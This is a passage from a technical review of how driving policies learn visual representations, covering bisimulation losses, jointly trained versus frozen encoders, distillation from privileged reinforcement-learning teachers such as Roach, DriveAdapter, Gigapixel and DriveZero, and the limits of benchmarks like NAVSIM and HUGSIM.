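$$J = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(z_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2$$

The first term adds up the absolute differences between the entries of the two latent vectors, and the second is the difference between the two rewards. $\hat P$ is a small network that predicts a bell curve for each entry of the next vector. $W_2$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of bell curves has to move to become the other. If the spreads are equal, it is the straight-line distance between the two means. The loss is zero when the distance between the latent vectors equals the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the two predictions.

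Two frames of the same empty highway, one at noon and one at sunset, might have the vectors (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.9), which are 1.2 apart. Both cars earn the same reward, so the second term, the reward difference, is zero. The sky will still differ a moment later, so $\hat P$ at first predicts next vectors about 1.2 apart, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target distance is 1.19. Training therefore shrinks the gap by about 1% each time the vectors reach their target distance. After some 70 such rounds the gap has halved, and it keeps shrinking towards zero because the rewards never differ.

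One car is on a clear road, and another is so close to a stopped truck that they will collide on the next step. In Zhang's highway task, a car earns one point per metre and loses $10^{-4}$ points per newton-second of impact. A 1,500 kg car that stops dead from 20 m/s takes an impact of 30,000 newton-seconds and loses 3 points. The two cars earn the same reward on the current step, but their rewards differ by 3 on the next. Ignoring everything after the crash, the target distance between their current vectors is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. If the vectors are only 0.5 apart, the loss is 6.1, and training pushes them further apart. At 20 steps a second, the target one second before the crash is still 2.45.

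The discounted term succeeds where predicting the immediate reward could not in Rakelly's traffic-light example, because it carries the penalty for crossing on red back to the states where the car is still approaching the light. This works only if the reward penalises running a red light and the policy has run some.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a vector trained this way keeps everything that influences the reward, so it also works for any new reward that depends on nothing else. They tested this by training an encoder while a simulated robot learned to walk, then freezing its weights and using it to teach the robot to stand and to run. By the same argument, the encoder would not work for a task that depends on other things. For example, an encoder trained on a highway reward need not record traffic lights, so a city policy could not rely on it.

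Their guarantee about the quality of the vector is weak for driving. Suppose the encoder merges all scenes that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one another. The best achievable return, calculated from the merged scenes, is then wrong by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

where $c$, which has to be at least $\gamma$, is the weight on the future in the version of the distance that the proof uses. With both at 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times $\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100 and the largest possible distance is 1. Merging scenes only 0.005 apart already allows an error as large as the whole range of returns. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

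### The highway test and its replication

In the CARLA test, the car drove along the highway of Town04 among 20 other vehicles for up to 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. Images from five roof cameras were joined into one 84×420-pixel image covering 300 degrees. The policy learned by soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards varied actions. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy, the encoder and $\hat P$ in turn, because one combined loss was less stable. The critic's loss also updated the encoder, so the reward affected the encoder through both that loss and the encoder's own.

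They compared the method with plain SAC, whose encoder learns only from the critic, and with DeepMDP, which trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next vector. The figures are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

| | Plain SAC | DeepMDP | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
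| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

Bisimulation gave the longest drives and the calmest steering, although its crashes were harder than DeepMDP's. Encoders trained by reconstruction or by a contrastive loss did poorly. None of the cars drove well. A car that held 20 m/s for the whole episode would cover a kilometre, and all of them fell well short of that. The comparison used only three runs per method.

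Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, found a flaw in the loss. The loss compares two scenes using one action for each, and the policy draws those actions independently. When a frame is compared with itself, the policy might steer at 0.1 in one draw and 0.3 in the other, and the steering penalty then makes the two rewards differ by 0.2. This puts the target distance above zero, but a vector's distance from itself is always zero, so no encoder can satisfy the loss. They correct this by using the same random draw for both actions.

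The experiments tested the correction on six simulated robot tasks with moving video backgrounds and a moving camera. All versions in the table also augment the training images with random shifts. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Augmentation only | With the original loss | With the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 311 | 132 | 735 |
| Swing up a pole | 229 | 207 | 270 |
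| Run (two-legged cheetah) | 145 | 134 | 146 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 293 | 144 | 487 |
| Reach a target | 613 | 410 | 574 |
| Walk | 142 | 150 | 472 |

The original loss lowered the score in five of the six tasks. The corrected loss raised it a great deal in three and slightly in one, but it gave little or no improvement in the others. Bertran and colleagues say they don't know why only some tasks benefit.

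Bertran and colleagues then repeated the highway experiment with the same cameras and reward, without augmentation. They changed the network slightly so that the actor and the critic shared one encoder, which processed each stacked frame separately and turned it into 50 numbers. After 500,000 steps and five runs per method, plain SAC earned 168 ± 9 per episode, the original bisimulation method 160 ± 7, and the corrected loss 157 ± 11. Two further versions, which compare the policy's actions instead of the rewards, earned 158 ± 11 and 148 ± 23. They conclude that the original network suited the task poorly and that bisimulation had made up for its weaknesses.

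In *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Chen and Liu (2023) ran almost the same highway task but left bisimulation out because they, too, could not reproduce the expected performance with its public code. Their method trains the encoder to predict the sequence of actions that the current policy would take, on the reasoning that background scenery does not move in step with the car's controls. It reached a reward of 193 per episode and drove 219 metres, compared with rewards of 149 for a contrastive method, 123 for random image shifts and 111 for a method that learns from sequences of rewards. These are each method's best scores over three runs, and the comparison omits plain SAC. By design, the loss favours details that the policy's actions already depend on, so it gives the encoder little reason to record a hazard that the policy still ignores.

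The highway results therefore do not show that a reward-based distance helps a car drive. They also do not show whether joint training beats separate training, because plain SAC also trains its encoder by reward, and neither group included an encoder trained in advance and then frozen.

### Why the critic's errors damage an encoder

Plain SAC worked on a highway with small images. City streets are harder for the encoder, and Toromanoff and colleagues had failed to train a ResNet-18 there from reward alone. In *RLAD*, Coelho, Oliveira and Santos (2023) tried to make joint training of the encoder and policy work in CARLA's towns.

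Their explanation of the earlier failures starts with the critic's loss:

$$\big(Q(z,a) - y\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma\big(\min_k Q_k(z',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid z')\big)$$

Here $z'$ is the next latent vector and $a'$ is the policy's next action. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. The last term is the bonus for varied actions. Apart from the reward $r$, the target is computed from the outputs of the networks, including the encoder, so the target is mostly noise early in training.

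An image encoder has enough weights to fit that noise, and can do so by memorising individual frames. It uses patterns in its feature maps that change abruptly from one position to the next and don't correspond to anything in the street. Those features are then used to compute the next round of targets, so the network fits its own mistakes. Coelho and colleagues call this catastrophic self-overfitting. The corrections from the loss also become jagged, with large positive values beside large negative ones. Because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, these corrections pull it in opposite directions, and training can settle early on poor features.

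RLAD counters this in two ways. It shifts each image at random by up to eight pixels, which makes exact frames harder to memorise. After every convolution, it also adds a layer called A-LIX, which randomly mixes each value in a feature map with its neighbours. This mixing changes the features little if neighbouring values are similar, but it has a stronger effect on the gradients passed back through the layer during training.

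Suppose the corrections for four neighbouring positions are +4, −4, +4 and −4. If the layer averages each value with the next, each inner position receives a correction of zero, the average of +4 and −4. Four corrections of +1 would pass through unchanged. The layer therefore removes corrections that differ from one position to the next and keeps those that are similar over an area. Removing A-LIX lowered the average return by 33%.

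The encoder also had to be small. Driving systems that learn by imitation often use networks such as ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, which Coelho and colleagues consider impractical to train on the weak signal from reward. An encoder of about 220,000 weights, designed for simpler scenes, could not represent a street well enough. Their encoder has nine convolutions and a final layer that outputs 256 numbers. They put its size at around one million weights, though the layers they list add up to about 635,000.

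With joint training, the replay buffer also has to store images instead of vectors. RLAD's buffer of 100,000 steps needs about 20 GB for its 256×256 colour frames, whereas 256-number vectors from a frozen encoder would need about 0.1 GB.

### How well the jointly trained car drove

Coelho and colleagues trained RLAD for a million steps, about 28 hours of driving at ten steps a second. They tested it on the NoCrash benchmark, in a town and weather not used in training. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without a collision. The four other methods in the comparison also train the encoder and the policy together. SAC+AE adds image reconstruction, CURL adds a contrastive loss, and DrQ adds random image shifts. DrQ-V2 is a later version of DrQ based on DDPG.

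| Method | Success, empty streets | Success, regular traffic | Success, dense traffic | Red lights run per km, regular traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+AE | 82% | 42% | 6% | 6.16 |
| CURL | 74% | 30% | 2% | 6.81 |
| DrQ | 94% | 42% | 10% | 7.35 |
| DrQ-V2 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 7.04 |
| RLAD | 94% | 62% | 32% | 5.10 |

RLAD matched DrQ on empty streets and outperformed it as traffic increased. In regular traffic, RLAD collided with 0.71 vehicles per kilometre, against 1.51 for DrQ. DrQ-V2 mostly learned to stand still, which Coelho and colleagues attribute to its use of DDPG. The table reports the best of three runs for each method, so all of them look better than they would on average.

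RLAD's encoder learned from traffic-light labels as well as the driving reward. In early trials the car did not learn to associate the colour of a light with the penalty for running it, so Coelho and colleagues added a loss that trains the encoder to classify the light as red, green or absent, using labels from the simulator. Removing this loss lowered the return by 33%. The most successful of these jointly trained systems therefore relied on the same kind of label that Toromanoff and colleagues had used for separate training. RLAD still ran more than five red lights per kilometre, which Coelho and colleagues describe as very poor compared with systems that learn by imitation and attribute to the small encoder.

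According to Coelho and colleagues, RLAD was not yet competitive with systems that train the encoder separately, whose encoders have about 25 times as many weights. They expect joint training to catch up, because it has already overtaken separate training on simulated robot tasks. The robot results are weak support for this because, as they point out, almost any change in the robot images matters for the task, whereas a street image is full of details that don't.

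### Large models and the cost of unfreezing

Driving models have grown far beyond RLAD's million weights, and recent systems usually seem to avoid training the encoder on the driving reward. Shi and colleagues froze CLEAR's encoder to save computing power and did not test an unfrozen version, so their results show how well a policy can perform with fixed features, but not whether fixed features are better.

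Reinforcement learning greatly improved driving on long routes, but only with a great deal of data. The starting model had a driving score of 18.4 out of 100. Training with 10 million samples and small batches lowered the score to 12.7, while 40 million samples raised it to 25.3 and 100 million to 39.9. Batch size grew along with the number of samples, so it is unclear which of the two mattered more. The gain was much smaller on the short routes of Bench2Drive, where a version of CLEAR built on the earlier model SimLingo scored 85.9, against 85.1 for SimLingo itself.

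CLEAR's six-day run used eight high-end graphics cards for the model and 32 older ones for the simulators, and collected roughly 190 samples a second. Rowe and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps. At CLEAR's speed, one billion would take two months. Unfreezing the encoder would slow each update further.

Faster simulation removes only part of this computation. Rowe and colleagues' simulator, Gigapixel, draws streets as plain boxes and strips and can supply 50,000 camera views a second on one graphics card. When they attached a large driving network, the network's computation became the bottleneck. *OPTED* (2026) attributes the heavy computation to the number of exploratory steps and the need to render sensor images at each one.

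Some systems try to avoid rendering images. *PerlAD* (2026) builds a simulation from recorded driving that represents the scene as geometry. Its planner learns the path by imitation and the speed by reward. On Bench2Drive, it improved the driving score by 10.29% over the previous end-to-end method trained by reinforcement learning. Another system, Pictura, does render images. According to *DriveZero* (2026), Pictura's fast rendering makes it possible to train a policy against copies of itself (self-play) directly from camera views. *DriveZero* does not include its own camera network in closed-loop training.

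Some papers freeze the encoder for reasons other than computing power. *CRAFT* (2026) improves already trained driving policies by reinforcement learning but updates only the parts that choose between candidate paths. In one of the policies, these are the final layers, which assign a probability to each of 512 paths. The reward is sparse, and this restriction lets it change which path the car chooses without altering how the system perceives the street. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which trains robots to navigate from colour and depth images, freezes the encoder and the first layers after it to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites useful features learned earlier.

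Raw2Drive's driving score fell by almost half when Yang and colleagues also trained its camera model to predict the reward. Predicting rewards differs from learning from a critic's errors, but in both cases a noisy signal from the reward changes the features.

### Adapting the encoder without reward

An encoder can also adapt to driving by learning from recorded human paths, which supply a target for every frame. Because this signal is stronger than the reward, the results help distinguish between two possible objections to joint training, that the reward is too weak and that changing a good encoder does harm.

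*FROST-Drive* supports the second objection. It trained planners on Waymo's collection of 4,021 recorded scenes, chosen for rare events such as construction zones and obstacles on freeways. Plans score from 0 to 10. A plan scores 10 if its positions after three and five seconds are within a tolerance of the recorded path, and the score falls to a tenth of that when the error reaches twice the tolerance. At speeds above 11 m/s, the tolerance at five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road.

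*DA-WAM* (2026) found the opposite with four versions of V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder trained on video. It compared them on NAVSIM.

| Encoder | Test | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs | Waymo, 0–10 | 7.39 | 7.79 |
| From a vision-language model with 14 billion weights | Waymo, 0–10 | 8.17 | 8.13 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, ViT-B | NAVSIM, 0–100 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, ViT-L | NAVSIM, 0–100 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
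| V-JEPA 2.1, ViT-g | NAVSIM, 0–100 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, ViT-G | NAVSIM, 0–100 | 81.5 | 87.9 |

*FROST-Drive* describes its frozen encoder as significantly better than full fine-tuning. This is true compared with an ordinary fine-tuned encoder, which scored 7.79. The frozen vision-language encoder scored only 0.04 points better than the same encoder fine-tuned, although its average path error over five seconds was also lower, at 1.88 metres against 2.19. Fine-tuning improved the ordinary encoder. Freezing therefore seems to help only when the encoder already carries a lot of useful knowledge, and even then not by much.

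The gaps in *DA-WAM* are larger, at 1.9 to 6.4 points, though each figure comes from a single run. The largest gap is for the one encoder whose frozen version used a different batch size. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement, because general knowledge should help most with the rare events in Waymo's scenes. Other imitation results on NAVSIM agree with *DA-WAM*, with ReDrive and DrivoR both scoring several points lower with frozen encoders.

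Adapting the encoder usually helps when the training signal is recorded paths, so changing it is not harmful in itself. This suggests that joint training fails more because the reward is sparse and noisy than because the encoder changes.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025), which tests tasks other than driving, freezes the first three layers of a pretrained encoder and trains the last layer together with a world model, whose losses include one for predicting the reward. The early layers keep their general features, while the last one adapts to the new images. In driving, this might avoid the size limit that Coelho and colleagues ran into, because the reward would have to train only the last layer of a large encoder.

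## Can a policy learn from the simulator's true state and be given cameras afterwards?

Joint training is slow because the reward is a weak signal for a large encoder and because every trial step needs a camera image. A simulator offers a way around both problems, because a policy can learn to drive from the exact positions, map and signal states that it already stores, with no images and no encoder. Researchers call such a policy a privileged teacher, because it receives information that a real car would not have. The cameras come in afterwards:

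1. The teacher learns to drive by reinforcement learning on the simulator's true state.
2. The teacher works out what it would do at many moments for which camera images also exist.
3. A second network, the student, receives only the images and learns to reproduce the teacher's output. This is a form of distillation. The loss is the gap between the two outputs, so every frame corrects the student directly, as a labelled image would.

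A variant of step 3 keeps the teacher as the driver and trains an encoder to supply the input that the teacher expects.

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used the two-stage idea in CARLA with a teacher trained by imitation. Its camera-based student was the first system to succeed in every episode of the original CARLA benchmark. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes Roach, whose teacher learned by reinforcement learning from a labelled view from above. Roach's single-camera student learned from the teacher's chosen action and was also trained to match its probabilities for other actions, its estimates of future reward and its latent features. In dense traffic on the NoCrash benchmark, the student drove as well as the teacher.

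### Keeping the teacher as the driver

On harder routes, the student drove much worse than its teacher. *DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared several systems on Town05 Long, a set of long CARLA routes with staged hazards. The Roach teacher had a driving score of 74.2 out of 100, and its student had 41.6. The student had to learn to drive from scratch, although the teacher could already drive well.

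Jia and colleagues therefore froze the teacher and trained a perception network to produce the teacher's input, an overhead map, from four cameras and a laser scanner. With these maps, the teacher scored 8.9. The maps had a mean overlap of only 0.35 with the correct ones. Vehicles were blurred or incomplete, and some traffic lights had the wrong state. The teacher had trained only on perfect maps, so the flawed ones created a distribution shift between encoder and policy, even when the camera images were familiar.

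They then tried having the perception network skip the map and output the teacher's deeper activations, which the rest of the frozen teacher turned into an action.

| What the perception network learned to produce | Driving score | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| The overhead map | 8.9 | 93.2% |
| Features after the teacher's 2nd convolution | 16.0 | 88.9% |
| Features after the 4th convolution | 19.0 | 88.2% |
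| Features after the 6th convolution | 36.9 | 94.9% |
| The teacher's latent vector | 39.0 | 100% |
| The action itself, without the frozen teacher | 39.2 | 61.2% |

The score rose as the target moved deeper, probably because errors then pass through fewer layers. The last two rows have almost the same score, but the cars drove differently. With the latent vector as the target, the car finished every route but committed many infractions. The car that copied actions committed fewer infractions but often got stuck.

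DriveAdapter, their final system, keeps the map and corrects the teacher's features layer by layer. Before each layer $i$ of the frozen teacher, a small trainable network called an adapter takes the previous layer's output $H_{i-1}$ together with the perception network's own features $F_{i-1}$, and the teacher's layer processes the result:

$$H_i = \text{Teacher}_i\big(\text{Adapter}_{i-1}([H_{i-1};\,F_{i-1}])\big)$$

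The loss trains each adapter to output what the teacher would have computed from the perfect map, which raised the score to 61.7. Without the perception network's own features, the score was 34.8 because the adapters could not recover details missing from the drawn map. When Jia and colleagues unfroze the teacher, the score fell to 49.0, which they attribute to the teacher forgetting what it had learned by trial and error.

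A frozen teacher also passes on its faults. Roach tends to stop too far behind the stop line, then pull away at the same moment as a neighbouring vehicle and collide with it, and DriveAdapter did the same. Hand-written rules such as emergency braking raised the teacher's score from 74.2 to 87.0. Wherever a rule overrode the teacher, Jia and colleagues trained the adapters on the rule's action instead of the teacher's features. Without that action loss, DriveAdapter scored 47.1 and had many more collisions.

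### Gigapixel: a student that drives while it learns

Rowe and colleagues trained a teacher with 2.7 million parameters for 25 billion steps of 0.3 seconds each, or nearly 240 years of driving. Training took 24 hours on eight graphics cards. The teacher's reward includes penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. Each simulated car received different weights for these terms, so a single policy learned both cautious and aggressive styles.

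The student, a version of DrivoR, then learned from Gigapixel's box-and-strip pictures by a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student drives, and the teacher labels the situations that the student gets into:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim d_{\text{student}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi^\theta_{\text{student}}(o_{\text{pix}}(S)),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_{\text{vec}}(S))\big)\Big]$$

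$S$ is a situation drawn from the student's own driving, $o_{\text{pix}}$ is the picture the student receives, and $o_{\text{vec}}$ is the list of exact positions the teacher receives. The system copies the simulator at that moment, lets the teacher drive the copy for four seconds, and uses the resulting path as the student's target. The student drives every vehicle in the scene, so each one supplies training data. In a test with a small network, this method passed a driving score of 60 in about one three-thousandth of the steps that reinforcement learning from the same pictures needed.

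A student trained on plain boxes cannot yet interpret a real street. Rowe and colleagues paired about 100,000 recorded camera frames with Gigapixel's drawings of the same moments, froze the planning half of the network, and trained the perception half on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert E^{\text{real}} - E^{\text{sim}}\big\rVert_2^2$$

$E^{\text{real}}$ and $E^{\text{sim}}$ are the features of the photograph and the drawing, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ is the difference between the paths planned from those features. This training makes new features fit an existing policy, like the alignment layers that repaired a policy after an encoder update.

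They tested the result on HUGSIM, which reconstructs real recorded streets in 3D and renders new camera images as the car moves, so the test is closed loop. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average of step scores, and a step scores zero if the car collides or leaves the road. A student that plans a single path scored 33.2. It scored 18.5 without the feature term in the loss, and 15.8 when the planning half was also free to change. Matching only the final path was not enough to transfer the driving skill to photographs.

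The full student, which chooses among 64 paths, scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained on human paths. The student did worse in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the network trained on human paths drives fast and tends to outrun the hostile cars. Across all scenes, that network's average collision speed was 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the student.

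*Pictura* (2026) describes a further variant, TerraTransfer, which aligns a vision network with the latent space of a policy trained on exact positions.

### DriveZero: training the teacher

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (September 2026) trains perception and driving separately on a very large scale and then joins them. Its teacher, DriveRL, has 5.7 million weights. It receives the last 0.8 seconds of movement for up to 95 other road users, up to 256 pieces of map with the state of any associated traffic light, and two points that the car should reach soon.

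DriveRL controls the jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and the steering rate. For each control, it outputs two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that shape a single-peaked probability curve between the lowest and highest allowed commands. It samples a command from this curve during training and uses the peak in testing. The peak lies a fraction $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+\beta-2)$ of the way along the range. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, that fraction is two thirds, so for jerk, which ranges from −8 to 5 m/s³, the command is about 0.7 m/s³.

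The reward at each step is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the penalty for a serious event (−1 for a collision, around −2 for leaving the road), $d_t$ is 1 if that event ends the drive, and $g_t$ is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal. The six scores $q$ run from 0 to 1 and cover lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The scores are multiplied, so six scores of 0.9 give 0.53, and a single score of zero makes the product zero. A drive lasts 110 steps, so perfect driving earns a total of 1 from this part of the reward.

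Each simulated world starts from a recorded scene in nuPlan, a collection of real drives. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in half of the worlds and adjust their speed by a simple car-following rule in the rest. Some vehicles in front of the policy's car brake hard without warning, which is rare in the recordings. Once the policy's car has left its recorded path, a vehicle that enters the recording late could appear on top of it. The simulator therefore adds such a vehicle only if the policy's car is still within five metres of its own recorded position and the new vehicle would not overlap another road user.

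Xiaomi's team trained DriveRL with PPO for about 21 hours, running 196,608 worlds in parallel on 96 graphics cards. The settings allow for about 52 billion steps of 0.2 seconds, or about 330 years of driving. CLEAR collected 190 samples a second with rendered images, and at that rate 52 billion would take nearly nine years.

On nuPlan's own closed-loop tests, which also use no images, DriveRL averaged 93.0 out of 100 over six settings. Replaying the human drivers' recorded paths averaged 83.1, but in three of the settings traffic can depart from the recording, and a replayed path cannot respond. In the other three, where traffic follows the recording, DriveRL led by 0.5 to 4.0 points.

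Neither DriveRL's reward nor nuPlan's score penalises running red lights. When the team added a penalty for this in a separate, smaller experiment, the share of scenes with a violation fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but the nuPlan score fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points in every setting. The reported teacher was trained without the penalty. DriveRL does receive the state of the lights, and it can learn something about them from the traffic it has to avoid.

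### DriveZero: the encoder and the student

The DriveVFM encoder learned to copy four frozen vision models: DINOv3, SigLIP2, Depth Anything V2 and SAM, which adds object boundaries. The encoder of Li, Li and colleagues copied the first two and a later version of Depth Anything. DriveVFM trained without manual labels on a mix of web photographs and driving images, for 800,000 updates of 2,048 images each. Before training, its team rescaled each model's patch features to a similar spread so that the model with the largest numbers would not dominate the loss.

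The student, also called DriveZero, takes four camera images and uses DriveVFM with its weights frozen apart from small added ones. Of about 338 million weights in total, 18.6 million can change. Sixteen register tokens per camera pass the scene to a planner, which proposes 64 paths. The frozen teacher, starting from the same recorded moment, drives for four seconds in the simulator to produce a target path $\tau^T$, and the loss corrects only the proposal that came closest:

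$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = \min_{m}\, \text{dist}(\hat\tau_m, \tau^T)$$

This lets different proposals specialise in different manoeuvres. A second branch learns to predict how NAVSIM would score each proposal, and the car follows the one with the highest predicted score. This student learns from about 100,000 recorded moments and, unlike Gigapixel's, never drives during training.

Unlike recordings of human driving, the teacher can produce paths for drives that never happened. Given a different goal, it can plan a left turn at a junction where the recorded driver went straight. A small version of the student scored 93.9 on NAVSIM when it learned from human paths, 93.6 from the teacher's paths, and 94.4 from the teacher's paths with such altered goals. The teacher's paths were therefore better than the human ones only with altered goals. Replacing DINOv3 with DriveVFM as the small student's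 encoder raised its score from 93.9 to 94.4. *DriveZero* gives a single score for each version, so some of these differences could be chance.

### What the scores measure

DriveZero scored 94.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, the same as the human driver. DriveZero-Scale, a variant that also learned from 237,000 simulated scenes, scored 95.3.

NAVSIM scores a single four-second path planned from one recorded moment. The planner receives no new images during those four seconds and cannot correct its path, so the test doesn't measure what the car would do after its own small errors put it in an unfamiliar position. Other vehicles also don't react to the plan, even when it would force a driver to brake.

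The half-point lead over the human driver also comes entirely from progress.

| | Avoids at-fault collisions | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

*DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human driver hesitated or stayed stopped on a clear road while the student drove on. The student scores higher for this, but the human may have waited for a reason missing from the recording's labels. The student also chooses its path with a branch trained on the benchmark's scoring formula, which the human drivers were not following.

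On the second version of NAVSIM, DriveZero scored 51.5, the teacher 55.6 and DriveZero-Scale 57.1. Most of the gain from the simulated scenes came in the benchmark's added stage, which tests recovery from bad positions.

HUGSIM is the stricter test because it is closed loop. DriveZero scored 39.4 and DriveZero-Scale 46.6, the best result in the comparison and 8.1 points above Gigapixel. DriveZero-Scale completed 54.5% of its routes on average. It scored 81.9 in the easy scenes but 24.7 and 27.6 in the two hardest groups. Matching a human on NAVSIM is therefore weak evidence that the car would reach its destination.

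Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet of real cars, including on a crowded urban road. Those cars used the teacher, not the camera student, and the teacher received its input from the cars' detection and mapping software. The team had mixed recorded outputs of that software, including its errors, into training, which addresses the problem that made the frozen Roach fail. The evidence is a demonstration video, without figures for distance or interventions.

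### PerlAD: exact positions in the reward only

*PerlAD* has no teacher network. Its perception network learns from labelled objects and road markings, then stays frozen. It passes the planner 900 vectors for possible road users and 100 for map elements, each made up of 256 numbers. The planner picks a path and then one of 13 target speeds.

For each recorded frame, the system tries 32 speeds drawn from the policy and simulates two seconds of movement for each. Hitting a pedestrian costs 50, a vehicle 30 and a traffic cone 10. Progress along the path earns at most 1. The policy becomes more likely to choose speeds that did better than the group:

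$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training uses the exact positions of other road users to compute $R_i$, the reward for speed $i$, while the policy's input comes from cameras throughout. Late in training, a prediction network lets other vehicles respond to the car's plan.

On ten difficult Bench2Drive routes, a version that learned its speeds by imitation scored 32.8 and completed no route successfully. Learning the speeds from reward instead raised the score to 65.0, and the full system scored 74.0. Collisions fell from 0.74 to 0.09 per hundred metres.

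The systems differ most in what the perception part hands to the part that drives:

| System | How the driving was learned | What perception passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Roach student | Copying an RL teacher | Camera features trained to match the teacher's latent features |
| DriveAdapter | RL on true maps, then frozen | A predicted overhead map, plus features that correct each layer |
| Gigapixel | Copying an RL teacher while driving | 64 register tokens, matched to those for simple drawings |
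| DriveZero | Copying an RL teacher's paths on recordings | 64 register tokens from an encoder that copied four vision models |
| PerlAD | RL for speed, imitation for the path | 1,000 vectors for road users and map elements |

### Copying the wrong cue

A student that learns only from correct actions can come to rely on a cue that merely accompanies them, which is called causal confusion. Jia and colleagues describe the best-known case, the inertia problem. At a junction, the teacher and the cars around it stop because of the traffic light. The cars cover far more of the image than the light does, so the student learns to copy them. If the student later reaches a junction with no other cars, or with all of them behind it, it may never move.

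Suppose the behaviour of neighbouring cars matches the correct action in 95% of the training frames. A student that copies them is right 95% of the time, so learning to find the few red or green pixels of the traffic light would improve its training accuracy only slightly. A policy that learns from reward can also rely on the wrong cue, but trial and error puts it in situations where the cue fails. For example, it gets no reward for sitting still at a green light when there are no other cars around.

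In Jia and colleagues' comparison, the student that copied actions completed 61% of its routes. DriveAdapter, which keeps the teacher's decision-making, completed 92%. When they removed the loss that keeps the features close to the teacher's, so that the adapters learned only from actions, completion fell to 69%.

DAgger addresses the problem through the data. If Gigapixel's student stalls at an empty junction, it learns from the teacher's path for that moment, which leads across the junction. On HUGSIM, the single-path student scored 18.6 when it learned only from the teacher's drives, 30.1 with ordinary DAgger, and 33.2 when the student controlled all the vehicles. PerlAD relies on reward instead. Its imitation version tended to collide or get stuck at the start.

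*DriveZero*'s altered goals address a narrower version of the problem. They pair the same image with several commands and a different path for each, so the student cannot guess the manoeuvre from the scenery. The surrounding cars don't change, however, so the student could still learn to copy them at a junction. *DriveZero* does not test for this.

Navigation cues can mislead a policy too. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that TransFuser++, which learns by imitation, often steered straight for the next point on its route, even when an obstacle was in the way. In the training drives, heading for that point was nearly always right. The network added the point in a small final layer, after processing the camera features. When the researchers fed it in earlier, alongside those features, the driving score on Longest6 v2, a set of two-kilometre CARLA routes, rose from 34.1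 to 40.7.

### The pedestrian behind the van

Even a student that copies the teacher as well as its camera images allow can fail when the teacher reacts to something the camera can't see. Suppose a pedestrian behind a van parked at the kerb is about to step out. The teacher has the pedestrian's exact position and brakes, but the student's camera shows only the van. In most scenes that look like this there is no pedestrian, and the teacher drives on at full speed. The student therefore receives two different targets for the same image and can't tell from the image which one applies.

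With PerlAD's reward figures, passing the van at 10 m/s gives a reward of 1, passing at 5 m/s (slow enough to stop in time) gives 0.5, and hitting a pedestrian gives −50. Suppose a pedestrian is there in 5% of cases.

| Driver | Speed without a pedestrian | Speed with a hidden pedestrian | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with exact positions | 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 0.975 |
| Student that copies the usual speed | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | −1.55 |
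| Best possible driver with a camera | 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 0.5 |

The best driver with a camera slows down for every such van, because under these rewards slowing down gives a higher average reward whenever more than about one van in a hundred hides a pedestrian. The teacher never demonstrates this caution because it doesn't need it. A student trained on squared error learns the average of the teacher's speeds, 9.75 m/s. A student trained on absolute error, like Gigapixel's single-path student, learns the median, 10 m/s, and the rare braking has no effect.

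More data doesn't help, because it contains the same contradiction. DAgger doesn't help either, because the teacher still labels the student's situations using positions the student doesn't have. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion can make the teacher's action impossible to recover from the image. They gave the teacher the same coarse navigation commands as the student, but the teacher still receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles. DriveRL selects road users by their distance from the car, without checking whether a camera could see them.

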